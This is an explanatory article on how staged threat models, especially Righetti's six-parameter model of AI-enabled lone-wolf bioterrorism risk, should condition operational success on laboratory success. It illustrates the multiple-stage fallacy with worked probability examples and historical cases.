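# Correlation between laboratory and operational success in threat models, and when to condition one on the other

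## The two success rates in a threat model

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including who might cause it, what they would have to accomplish, and what might stop them. Analysts studying whether AI systems raise the risk of biological terrorism often build such a model in stages, estimate a probability for each stage, and multiply the probabilities. One stage is *laboratory success*, in which an actor completes the technical work under good conditions, with equipment and without interference. Another is *operational success*, in which an actor overcomes the real-world obstacles that a laboratory test leaves out, such as acquiring materials and avoiding detection.

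Suppose that 1% of a group could do the laboratory work and 20% of the same group could do the operational work. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, or one person in 500, who could do both. That is correct if the people who can do the laboratory work are as likely as anyone else in the group to manage the operational work. If all of them can manage it, the share is 1%. If none of them can, which would be surprising, the share is zero. The two percentages are consistent with any share in that range, so a risk estimate that multiplies them can be five times too low even when both are correct.

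Righetti (2025) encountered this problem with similar figures while trying to work out what AI capability test results imply about the yearly risk of an attack. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

### Why analysts split a threat into stages

The practice comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system or operator action could succeed or fail. Analysts assign a probability to each branch and multiply the probabilities along each path.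 The method is useful because engineers can collect records of how often pumps and valves fail even if they have never seen the accident itself.

Bioterrorism has the same shortage of direct data. Attacks have been very rare, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so analysts can't estimate the risk from past frequency. They can still ask how many people have the relevant training, or how often novices succeed at a laboratory task.

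There are also practical reasons to ask narrower questions. An expert who gets one broad question ("how likely is an attack?") has to weigh many considerations at once, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the answer less accurate. Answers to narrower questions are easier to estimate and to connect to a specific test result. They also show which step is the bottleneck, where more research or defences would help most.

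*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) argues for staged analysis from a more sceptical position. It describes a "biorisk chain", taken from earlier work by Sandberg and Nelson, that runs from a malicious or reckless intention through technical work to release. The studies it reviews mostly tested whether language models help people find information and make plans, which is an early part of the chain. Success there doesn't establish that overall risk has gone up, since the person still has to complete the later steps. The paper's reading of the evidence concerned the models of 2024 and is now dated, but its argument about the chain doesn't depend on how good the models are.

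Murray and colleagues warn that splitting an estimate into narrow sub-steps may lead experts to picture different mechanisms, so that the combined estimates describe no coherent scenario. The two success rates can be mismatched in a similar way if one is estimated for a small, capable minority and the other for everybody, because their product then doesn't describe either group.

### Righetti's six-parameter model

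Righetti's model covers only "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". A lone wolf is an individual, or a group of at most five, who aims to cause harm and isn't directed by a terrorist organisation or a state. An epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. These definitions exclude state programmes. They also exclude Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, because more than five of its members worked on the effort.

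Righetti chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least capable actors today, which leaves more room for an AI system to change what they can do. The model excludes better-resourced actors, so its output is closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI than to an estimate of it. The group's small size also matters for the correlation between laboratory and operational success, because with one to five members, mostly the same people have to do both the technical work and the logistics, which a large organisation can assign to different people.

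The model has six parameters, whose initials spell ALORED:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, actors | Number of people with a given education and enough money to make an attempt |
| L, laboratory success | Share who could do the technical work under good conditions |
| O, operational success | Share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles |
| R, radicalization | Share who would actually pursue such an attack in a given year |
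| E, escalation | Probability that a release causes at least 10,000 deaths |
| D, damages | Expected deaths if it does |

Multiplied together they give a yearly toll:

**expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D**

A × L × O is the number of people who could carry out the work, whether or not they would. Multiplying by R gives the expected number of attacks a year, and multiplying that by E gives the expected number of epidemics a year. For numbers this small, the expected number of epidemics is nearly the same as the probability of at least one epidemic that year.

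Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups and then adds the results. The smallest group is the roughly 150,000 people worldwide with doctorates in "wet lab" biology, which is done at the bench with living material. The second is about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and sufficient funds. The third is about 200 million people with sufficient funds but neither qualification. Righetti notes that wealth or general initiative might have been used to sort people instead of education. The estimate of L also takes into account perseverance, meaning how long an actor keeps trying before giving up, although it is not a term in the formula.

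### What L and O measure

L is the percentage of actors in a group who could synthesise a known virus with a given amount of effort. L assumes that they have the necessary equipment and a working laboratory, and that law enforcement doesn't interfere. The model covers whether the virus could then cause an epidemic separately, under E.

O is the percentage of actors with the money and the ability to succeed in ideal laboratory conditions who "would overcome real-world challenges and succeed operationally". The broad categories of challenges are acquiring materials, setting up a working laboratory, avoiding detection, and dispersal.

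Both definitions concern what people could do if they tried, and neither orders the stages in time. In practice, an actor would need materials and a laboratory before doing any laboratory work. L is the "earlier" stage because the analyst applies it first, as a filter, and then considers only the people who pass.

The original's summary tables label the O row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". This is evidently a slip, since the arithmetic and the section that derives the figures both use them as success rates.

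Righetti gives two reasons for keeping L and O apart. One is that trials measure success only in laboratory conditions. The natural way to find out whether an AI system helps novices with laboratory work is a randomised trial, in which some participants get the AI system, others don't, and researchers compare how many in each arm finish the task. The difference is the system's *uplift*. Participants work in a functioning laboratory, with the equipment provided and no need to hide from anyone. Some people who finish the task in those conditions would fail outside them, so using the trial's success rate for real attackers would overestimate how many could succeed, and O corrects for this.

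The other reason is that a tool may help much more with one stage than with the other. An AI system might be excellent at troubleshooting laboratory work but add little to planning, or the reverse. Righetti therefore defines separate capability thresholds, an "AI Lab Coach" that affects L and an "AI Ops Coach" that affects O. Evidence for the effect on L would come from a laboratory trial, and evidence for the effect on O would come from an expert panel scoring written plans. A threat model with a single combined success rate would have no obvious place to enter either result.

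So O is already defined for people who could do the laboratory work, but most of the available evidence on O is not limited to them. A survey that Righetti draws on, for example, asked about the chances of any STEM graduate, not just graduates who had shown that they could succeed in a laboratory. The report also draws on past terrorist plots, which involve people whose laboratory ability is mostly unknown. An analyst who puts figures from these sources into the formula is using figures for a different population from the one it requires.

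### Ten thousand imagined actors

Of 10,000 imagined actors, 100 could do the laboratory work and 2,000 could handle the operational work, the same 1% and 20% as before.

Both percentages are *unconditional* probabilities, meaning that each is a share of the whole group. The unconditional operational rate, P(O), is 2,000 out of 10,000. The *joint* probability, P(L and O), is the share of the whole group who could do both. The *conditional* operational rate, P(O | L), is the share who would succeed operationally among the 100 who could do the laboratory work. (The vertical bar reads "given".) One rule connects them, and it holds whatever the relation between the stages:

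**P(L and O) = P(L) × P(O | L)**

The stages are *independent* if knowing that someone could do the laboratory work tells you nothing about whether they could handle the operational work. In that case P(O | L) equals P(O), and the rule shrinks to P(L) × P(O), the independent product. Here are two ways the 10,000 could divide, one with independence and one in which half of the laboratory-capable actors are operationally capable as well:

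| Of 10,000 actors | Stages independent | Stages correlated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Could do both | 20 | 50 |
| Laboratory work only | 80 | 50 |
| Operational work only | 1,980 | 1,950 |
| Neither | 7,920 | 7,950 |

In both columns, 100 people could do the laboratory work and 2,000 could do the operational work, so a perfect survey of the whole group on each question would give 1% and 20% in either case. But in the correlated column the conditional rate is 50%, and 2.5 times as many people could do both as in the independent column. The ratio P(O | L) / P(O), here 2.5, is the *adjustment factor*, the number by which an analyst has to multiply the independent product to get the probability that someone could do both. It equals 1 when the stages are independent.

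Among the 9,900 actors who could not do the laboratory work, the operational rate is 20% in the independent column and 19.7% in the correlated one, so looking at them wouldn't reveal the problem. The model is only about the actors who could do the laboratory work, and they are too few to move the average much.

The direction of the condition also matters. In the correlated column, half of the actors who could do the laboratory work could also handle the operational work, but only 50 of the 2,000 operationally capable actors, or 2.5%, could do the laboratory work. An analyst who asked experts for the second probability and used it in place of the first would underestimate the chance of operational success by a factor of 20.

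The word "correlated" can also mislead readers who think of the usual correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For the two yes-or-no traits in the right-hand column, that coefficient is only about 0.08. It would reach just 0.20 even if all 100 laboratory-capable actors were operationally capable, because one trait is so much rarer than the other. A coefficient that looks negligible can therefore accompany a large error in the joint count, so the conditional rate is safer to reason with.

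Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". They are sympathetic, because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Five parameters make ten pairs, and ten make forty-five. Righetti's six parameters make fifteen pairs, including L and O. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous ones, which is the right question in principle. They also allow for a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, that influences several steps, but they still list the remaining independence assumptions among their method's limitations.

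### Where the qualification came from

Several subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with strong track records in forecasting) read Righetti's earlier draft and pointed out that the laboratory and operational success rates might be strongly correlated. Righetti agreed and called this an important qualification. If people succeed at difficult laboratory tasks because they are unusually capable, or unusually willing to put in the effort, they should also do better than average at the operational tasks. The estimate should then use P(O | L), the probability of operational success given laboratory success, and there is "strong reason to think" that this exceeds P(O). Using P(O) instead would be what critics of estimates that multiply many probabilities call the multiple-stage fallacy.

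The three groups already account for some of the correlation. Righetti gives people with biology doctorates higher success rates than STEM graduates at both stages, so the model includes whatever part of the correlation education explains. The reviewers' point applies to the remaining differences within each group. It matters most for the novices, because the few who could do the laboratory work are likely to be unlike the rest.

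Righetti uses the same reasoning elsewhere in the report, in a rough check on L. He supposes a procedure with 14 difficult steps and a 3% chance of error at each, a rate borrowed from surgery, and multiplies the chances of success to get a 65% chance of completing all of them. Righetti cautions in a footnote that treating the steps as independent biases the result downwards, because a surgeon's success at ten operations is some reason to expect success at the eleventh.

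Righetti qualifies the reviewers' argument in another footnote, writing that conditioning on laboratory success will have little or no effect if that success is mostly luck rather than skill. The 100 laboratory-capable actors would then be close to a random draw from the 10,000, with the same 20% operational success rate as everyone else, so about 20 of them could do both.

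## Why multiplying separate success rates can mislead

In shares of the whole group, the conditional operational rate is:

**P(O | L) = P(L and O) / P(L)**

Multiplying both sides by P(L) gives the rule from the last section, P(L and O) = P(L) × P(O | L), which is called the *chain rule*. The order of the stages doesn't matter. In the correlated version of the 10,000 actors, starting with laboratory success gives 1% × 50%, and starting with operational success gives 20% × 2.5%, both of which come to 50 people. With more stages, each new probability is conditional on everything before it: P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

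An analyst who uses the independent product is off by P(L and O) − P(L) × P(O). If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this difference is the *covariance* of the two outcomes, written Cov(L, O). Dividing it by P(L) gives the error in the operational rate:

**P(O | L) = P(O) + Cov(L, O) / P(L)**

For the 10,000 actors, the covariance is only 0.5% minus 0.2%, or 0.003. But dividing it by P(L), which is 0.01, gives 30 percentage points, which raises the operational rate from 20% to 50%.

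### Small correlations and rare successes

The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two outcomes' standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.10 for P(L) = 1% and 0.40 for P(O) = 20%. For the 10,000 actors, the coefficient is 0.003 / 0.04, or about 0.075.

The rarer laboratory success is, the more a given correlation does. This table holds P(O) at 20% and the correlation at 0.05, and varies only P(L):

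| P(L) | Conditional operational rate | Adjustment factor | Largest possible correlation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 22% | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 24% | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 83% | 4.2 | 0.06 |

The last three values of P(L) are roughly Righetti's laboratory success rates, without AI help, for people with biology doctorates, STEM graduates and everyone else. The table doesn't prove that novices need a larger adjustment than biologists, because a correlation of 0.05 is weak in the 20% row but close to the maximum possible in the 0.1% row.

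Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts the case of Sally Clark, who spent three years in prison for murder before a court overturned her conviction. Her two infant sons had died suddenly, about a year apart, and the case against her relied partly on the mistaken assumption that the deaths were independent. A paediatrician took the incidence of unexplained infant death in families like hers, about one in 8,500, multiplied it by itself, and testified that the probability of two such deaths was about one in 73 million. But there is evidence that these deaths run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or a shared environment. If the chance of a second death after a first were 1 in 100, the correlation between the two deaths would be only about 0.01, yet the probability of both would be one in 850,000, 85 times the paediatrician's figure.

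### The ceiling on the conditional rate

Anyone who could do both kinds of work belongs to the laboratory-capable group and to the operationally capable group, so P(L and O) can't be larger than either P(L) or P(O). Dividing by P(L) gives a ceiling:

**P(O | L) ≤ 1 and P(O | L) ≤ P(O) / P(L)**

With P(L) = 1% and P(O) = 20%, the ratio P(O)/P(L) is 20, so the conditional rate is limited only by the maximum of 1, and the adjustment factor could be as high as 5. The ratio limits the conditional rate only when laboratory success is more common than operational success. If 40% of a group could do the laboratory work and 20% could do the operational work, at most half of the laboratory-capable actors could do both. Suppose a panel of experts estimated the conditional rate for this group at 60%. Then 24% of the group could do both, which is more than the 20% who could do the operational work at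 all, so at least one of the three estimates must be wrong.

The same limits apply to the adjustment factor, which can't exceed either 1 / P(O) or 1 / P(L). Correlation can therefore raise the estimate most when both stages are hard. If half of a group could do the operational work, conditioning can at most double the estimate. If only 2% could do the operational work and 1% could do the laboratory work, conditioning might multiply the estimate by up to 50.

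### Nate Silver's six stages

The more stages a model has, the more the error can accumulate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, named this pattern the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, assigns each a reasonable-looking probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a very small number, even for outcomes that later happen.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts the standard example, a forecast of the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win, from an early "free-for-all" through the first state votes to a convention "endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver's published figure was 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Two remaining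 stages at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 75%.

Trump's nomination doesn't show that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to start low. If Silver's 6.25% was correct for the first four stages and the market's 75% was right for the last two, the starting forecast would have been 4.7%, more than twice his published 2% but still low. The market comparison is also a little unfair to him, because bettors in March knew how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals had dropped out, as well as that he had passed four stages.

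Still, the gap between 25% and 75% is large, and a simple model shows how it can arise. Suppose that in August an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing any stage, and a 90% chance that he is a weaker one, with a 45% chance. His overall chance of passing each stage is then 50%, which matches Silver's estimate. But a strong candidate is far more likely than a weak one to pass four stages, so after four successes the probability that he is strong rises from 10% to 69%. His chance of passing both remaining stages is now 68%, instead of 25%. His chance of passing all six, as calculated in August, is 8%, about five times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances. Each 50% estimate was correct for a stage considered alone, but the analyst needed the chance of passing each stage given that he had passed all the earlier ones.

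Morris (2016) notes that Silver's team at first compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, Republican candidates from the previous election. Both had left that race by early January 2012. The comparison was sensible when Trump had good polls in August but poor once he was winning primaries in March, because neither Cain nor Bachmann had got that far.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, checked the 2% differently. Every candidate has to gain attention, survive scrutiny, do well in early states and collect delegates. If each of the 17 original candidates had a 2% chance, their chances would add up to only 34%, even though somebody has to win. They acknowledge that some of Silver's hurdles appear to be specific to Trump, but argue that his rivals faced harder versions of the general hurdles because he was ahead in the polls. They say the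 main error is ignoring the dependence between stages, since whatever helps a candidate win one stage also helps with others, and the win itself creates momentum.

### Yudkowsky's three charges

Yudkowsky blames the fallacy on three habits:

1. People multiply unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.
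2. They treat every listed stage as necessary, when there may be other routes to the outcome.
3. They give probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list drives the product towards zero. A motivated sceptic can always add stages.

Righetti's reviewers also objected that the wrong kind of probability was used for laboratory success (L) and operational success (O). Their objection applies to a model with only two stages.

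Ignoring alternative routes is a separate mistake, which conditioning doesn't fix. Trump collected so many delegates that there was no convention fight, so he never needed to win Silver's sixth stage. In a threat model, the nearest equivalent is an actor who can try again after failing. If four steps each have a 70% chance of success, and each allows a second attempt with the same chance, the probability of passing all four rises from 24% to 69%. Some failures, such as being detected, may not allow a second attempt, so the size of this effect depends on what the stage contains.

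Middling probabilities distort the product most when there are many stages. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%. For the product to reach 90%, each stage would need a probability of about 99%, which many people would feel is overconfident. Arbital points out that the market's 75% for Trump's nomination required something like an 80% chance of getting enough delegates, then a 90% chance at the convention. Those figures would have sounded rash to anyone who had just read about overconfidence. This matters less for Righetti's model, which has few stages and some probabilities far from the middle. For instance, the estimated share of people who would attempt an attack is less than one in a million per year.

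Threat assessments sometimes describe their obstacles as "independent", which can hide a correlation between them. According to a summary of his paper *The Atomic Terrorist*, Mueller (2008) concluded that nuclear terrorism was extremely unlikely because a group would have to get past a series of independent barriers, including acquiring material, recruiting specialists and keeping the project secret. Barriers can be independent in the engineering sense, so that one still works if another fails, without being independent in the statistical sense. A locked door and an alarm may share no wiring, but a burglar who can defeat one is more likely than most people to be able to defeat the other. To justify multiplying unconditional rates, an analyst needs to know about the people who attempt the barriers as well as the barriers themselves.

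### Is decomposition itself at fault?

Yudkowsky called the approach "a doomed methodology" and recommended that nobody use it. He cited a blog post by Jeff Kaufman as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would allow someone frozen after death to be revived one day. He listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding them.

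Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional from the start. He had explained in a footnote to the original post that each one assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also considered alternative routes, and thought physical revival, as opposed to scanning and simulating the brain, had less than a 0.1% chance. On motivated scepticism, he said he had wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

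Kaufman conceded two of the difficulties. His first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and then reason as if one had seen them. He had tried to do this when estimating the chance that the plan would fail because simulating him was too expensive. He gave this a low probability because a world that could scan brains would probably have cheap and powerful computers. But he thought the difficulty of reasoning this way was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

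Kaufman's argument for the method was that businesses use it all the time. A company with a website estimates what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in a basket, and what share of those will pay. Kaufman said that such "conversion funnels" do much better than guessing the final rate directly, though he gave no data. The example is a good one, but the company measures its payment rate among people who have already filled a basket, so the figure is already conditional on the earlier steps. Analysts of bioterrorism have no comparable record of people who passed the laboratory stage, so they have to imagine that condition when they estimate later success rates.

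Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recently debated the multiple-stage fallacy with the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had divided the case for AI causing human extinction or disempowerment into five stages and arrived at a probability of 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages. He also pointed out that people make the reverse mistake, the *conjunction fallacy*, when they find a detailed story convincing and forget to multiply at all. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but said that calling the probabilities conditional doesn't remove the danger. If someone splits the next hundred years into yearly stages and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each one, because 99% seems reasonable for a year they know little about, they get a 63% chance that humanity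 doesn't survive.

The stages make a catastrophe look likely in that example and unlikely in Bentham's Bulldog's version. In both, the outcome that somebody split into stages is the one that looks unlikely. An analyst can test for this by also splitting the opposite outcome and checking whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

The chain rule still gives the correct product for any number of stages, provided every stage is necessary and the conditional probabilities are correct. The disagreement is about how well people can estimate those probabilities, and settling it would take a large collection of staged and unstaged forecasts. Kaufman observed that Yudkowsky had offered two examples, and Kaufman asked readers for more. An analyst can still separate L from O, but should write down whom each rate describes and be suspicious if the conditional estimate comes out close to the unconditional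 one for no stated reason.

### Dependence between steps within one stage

Even when an analyst separates the stages correctly, the problem remains if they calculate one of the rates by multiplying the success rates of smaller steps. Righetti does this twice, both times as a deliberately naive calculation. The laboratory version has 14 steps with a 3% error rate at each, which gives 0.97^14, or 65%. The operational version treats the four broad categories of challenge as independent steps, each with a failure rate of about 30%, the rate that a method for assessing human error in industry assigns to new and complex tasks. That gives 0.70^4, or 24% (Righetti's report gives about 25%).

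Righetti's remark that a surgeon's ten successful operations are a reason to expect an eleventh applies to both calculations, but not equally. Suppose half the people attempting the 14 steps make errors on 1% of steps and the other half on 5%, so the average is still 3%. The careful half would complete all 14 steps 87% of the time and the careless half 49%. Their average success rate would be 68%, barely above the 65% from the calculation that assumes independence.

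Suppose that half the people attempting the four operational steps fail each step 10% of the time and the other half fail each step 50% of the time, for an average failure rate of 30%. The more able half would complete all four steps 66% of the time and the other half only 6%, for an average of 36%. That is 1.5 times the 24% we would get by treating the steps as independent and multiplying the average success rates. Someone who has passed three steps has an 84% chance of passing the fourth, instead of 70%, because most people who get that far are from the more able half.

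An analyst who knows nothing about the people can still put limits on the overall success rate. The chance of completing every step is at most the chance of completing the hardest one, and the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure rates. For the 14 steps, the overall success rate must therefore be between 58% and 97%. For the four steps, the range is 0% to 70%, so the 24% depends much more on the assumption of independence than the 65% does.

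Correcting for dependence between the operational steps gives a better value of P(O), but it still isn't P(O | L). In the example, P(O) is 36% because half the group is able. If nine out of ten laboratory-capable actors came from the able half, their operational success rate would be 60%. The difference in ability would then cause two underestimates, one from treating the operational steps as independent and one from treating the two stages as independent. An analyst who corrected only the first would use 36% for operational success instead of 60%.

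### Errors in the opposite direction

An analyst trying to account for correlation may correct for it twice. Suppose the unconditional operational success rate is 12% and the correct adjustment factor is 2.5, so the conditional rate is 30%. An analyst who mistakes the 30% for an unconditional rate and multiplies by 2.5 again gets 75%. With an unconditional rate of 20%, the same mistake would give an impossible 125%, but here it can go unnoticed because 75% looks plausible.

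This is an easy mistake to make with Righetti's model, because the definition of O is already conditional but some of the evidence for it isn't. An analyst can tell which kind of figure they have from its denominator, the group of people in which someone counted or imagined the successes, but not from the parameter's name. A rate for a whole group needs adjusting before it goes into the formula, while a rate for people who have already shown they can do the laboratory work should be used as it is.

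Some success rates already include part of the adjustment for correlation. Righetti cites a study of 23 sophisticated, high-value heists, of which only five failed. He treats the resulting 78% success rate as an upper bound, partly because the cases are probably self-selected and the thieves had better resources than lone wolves. Raising that figure again because capable people do better would count the same advantage twice. Similarly, if the probabilities in Kaufman's cryonics estimate really were conditional, a reader who increased the result just because it came from a list of stages would make it less accurate.

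Dependence can also lower the estimate, as a card example from Fallacy Files shows. The chance of drawing an ace from a full deck is 4 in 52, or one in 13. If that ace is not returned to the deck, the chance that the next card is also an ace falls to 3 in 51, or one in 17. The chance of drawing two aces is therefore one in 221. Multiplying one in 13 by itself gives one in 169, which is about 30% too high.

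The covariance identity also applies when success at one stage goes with failure at the other, perhaps because the time an actor spends on one leaves less for the other. The covariance is then negative, and P(O | L) is lower than P(O). With P(L) = 1% and P(O) = 20%, a correlation of only −0.05 would reduce the conditional rate to about zero. With a weaker correlation of about −0.04, 5 of the 100 laboratory-capable actors would be able to do the operational work. Multiplying the separate rates would give 20, which is four times too high.

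## Why laboratory success may predict operational success

The reviewers of Righetti's draft expected the conditional operational rate to be higher than the unconditional one because of a *shared cause*, a trait or resource that raises the chance of success at both stages. The argument has three premises:

1. Actors in the same group differ in some trait, such as skill.
2. Actors with more of the trait are more likely to succeed in the laboratory.
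3. Actors with more of the trait are also more likely to succeed operationally.

If actors differ in a trait that helps in the laboratory, those who succeed there will have more of it, on average, than the group they came from. This effect is called *selection*. If the trait also helps with operational work, the actors who succeeded in the laboratory should do better than the group at operational work too, even if the laboratory work taught them nothing.

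The argument predicts only the direction of the correlation. Its size depends on how much the trait varies among actors and how much it helps at each stage. Even the direction could be wrong if another trait helps at one stage and hurts at the other.

### A group with two types of actor

Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 imagined actors are unusually capable. Each of them has a 40% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 70% chance of succeeding operationally. For everyone else the chances are 0.2% and 19%. Suppose also that the two stages are independent within each type, so that the only connection between them is which type an actor belongs to. These are the expected numbers:

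| | Capable | Others | Whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actors | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Could do the laboratory work | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Could do the operational work | 140 | 1,862 | 2,002 |
| Could do both | 56 | 4 | 60 |

The rates for the whole group are again about 1% and 20%. Multiplying them gives 20 people who could do both, but the actual number is 60, so the adjustment factor is 3.

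The capable actors are 2% of the group but 80% of those who succeed in the laboratory, because each of them is 200 times as likely as anyone else to succeed there. The conditional operational rate is therefore mostly their rate:

**P(O | L) = 80% × 70% + 20% × 19% ≈ 60%**

The operational stage is a much weaker filter. Capable actors are only about 3.7 times as likely as other actors to pass it, so they make up 7% of those who pass. They also have almost no effect on the unconditional operational rate, which would be 19% without them.

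With two types, the covariance of the two outcomes has a simple form. If w is the share of actors who are capable, then:

**Cov(L, O) = w(1 − w) × (gap in laboratory success) × (gap in operational success)**

In this example, the covariance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.398 × 0.51, or about 0.004. Dividing by P(L), which is about 0.01, gives the 40-percentage-point difference between 20% and 60%. Each factor corresponds to a premise of the argument. If everyone is the same type, or if the types do equally well at either stage, the covariance is zero and no adjustment is needed. If laboratory success is mostly luck, the laboratory gap is small, and so is the covariance. If the capable actors were worse than the others at operational work, the covariance would be negative.

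The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how many actors belong to each type, but the example shows that an analyst can describe every probability as conditional and still miss the correlation. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model a cyberattack as a sequence of phases and define each phase's probability as conditional on success in all earlier phases. Multiplying those probabilities is correct by the chain rule. But they acknowledge that their values don't depend on how capable the attacker is and that they neglect correlation between stages. In the two-type example, this would be like defining the operational rate as P(O | L) and then entering 20%.

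### General competence

Some laboratory skills are useful almost anywhere. Righetti describes troubleshooting an experiment as noticing that something has gone wrong, working out the likely cause, and knowing what to change. Someone who can do this in a laboratory can probably also notice the flaws in a plan. Other laboratory skills, such as handling instruments steadily, come from practice and have few uses elsewhere. Laboratory success therefore predicts operational success better when it depends on skills like troubleshooting.

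Actors with the same education seem to differ in talent. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed stressed this, and thought some novices might need years to learn the laboratory work while others would learn quite fast. If so, the few novices who succeed are likely to be the fast learners. These differences matter less when a large share of a group succeeds, because those who succeed are then closer to typical of the group.

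There is some evidence that general ability also helps terrorists operationally. *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) used Israeli Security Agency reports to study 148 Palestinian suicide bombers between 2000 and 2005. It found that older bombers and those with more than a high school education were less likely to fail or be caught. Neither age nor schooling is specific to carrying out an attack, so the advantage seems to come from general ability or experience.

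The study supports the shared-cause argument only indirectly. It has no equivalent of the laboratory stage, and the bombers' organisations gave more important targets to older and more educated bombers, so the bombers being compared did not all attempt the same task. If the important targets were also better guarded, the advantage of education would be larger than it looks. Still, this is one of the few studies that connect a measured personal trait to operational failure, and the connection is in the expected direction.

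### Perseverance

Righetti expects perseverance to raise the chance of success at both the laboratory and operational stages. He estimates that, of the actors who put in at least one month of effort, 32% continue for at least three months, 16% for six and 8% for twelve.

This pattern comes from several rough sources. Rose Hadshar, a researcher, read accounts of 13 plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons and 14 lone-wolf plots that mostly involved explosives, and judged how long each had taken. As a check, Righetti looked at how long people keep up diets and New Year's resolutions. The plot data has two opposing biases. Many plots ended in arrest, so the plotters might otherwise have persevered for longer, while people who gave up after a few weeks may never have come to anyone's attention.

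The laboratory figures come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters. The median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of laboratory success was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. These are judgements, because no trial had measured the rates, and the answers varied by orders of magnitude.

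To calculate a conditional operational rate from perseverance, an analyst also needs to know how operational success varies with effort. Nobody has estimated this, so the operational rates in the next table are assumptions. The table also assumes that nobody who stops within three months succeeds in the laboratory, and it applies the success rate at the start of each period to everyone who stops during that period.

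| Actor continues for | Share of actors | Laboratory success | Operational success (assumed) | Share of all laboratory successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Less than 3 months | 68% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 25% | 13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 35% | 29% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 45% | 58% |

Weighting the laboratory rates by the share of actors gives a P(L) of just under 1%, close to Righetti's estimate for STEM graduates. Weighting the operational rates the same way gives a P(O) of 21%. But most people who succeed in the laboratory kept going for a year or more, and weighting by the last column instead gives a P(O | L) of 39%. In this example, perseverance nearly doubles the operational rate with no difference in talent.

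The last column is less speculative than the operational rates. Righetti calculates from the survey that 63% of laboratory successes would come from actors who continue for at least a year, and 85% from those who continue for at least six months. Successful novices would therefore be a very persistent group, whether or not persistence helps them operationally.

Righetti's perseverance estimates have wide ranges. At the high end, 60%, 40% and 30% of actors would continue for three, six and twelve months, making P(O) 28% and P(O | L) 42%. At the low end, 20%, 7% and 2% would continue, making P(O) 18% and P(O | L) 36%. The adjustment factor is therefore between about 1.5 and 2.0, as long as the assumed operational rates are right. P(O | L) changes less than P(O) because people who give up early can't succeed in the laboratory, so their number affects only P(O).

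### Money and professional standing

Money can affect success at both stages, but it probably adds little to the correlation in this model. The actor count already excludes people who couldn't afford an attempt, and the definition of L assumes that the actor has the necessary equipment. Money can still help in the laboratory by paying for training or time away from a job, but its larger effect is probably on O, which includes acquiring materials and setting up a working laboratory. A resource that helps a lot at one stage and only a little at the other produces a small covariance.

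Money is also correlated with education. Righetti cites research that found American four-year college graduates had a median household net worth of about $300,000, three times the median for all families. An analyst who has already given more educated groups higher success rates has therefore included some of the effect of money.

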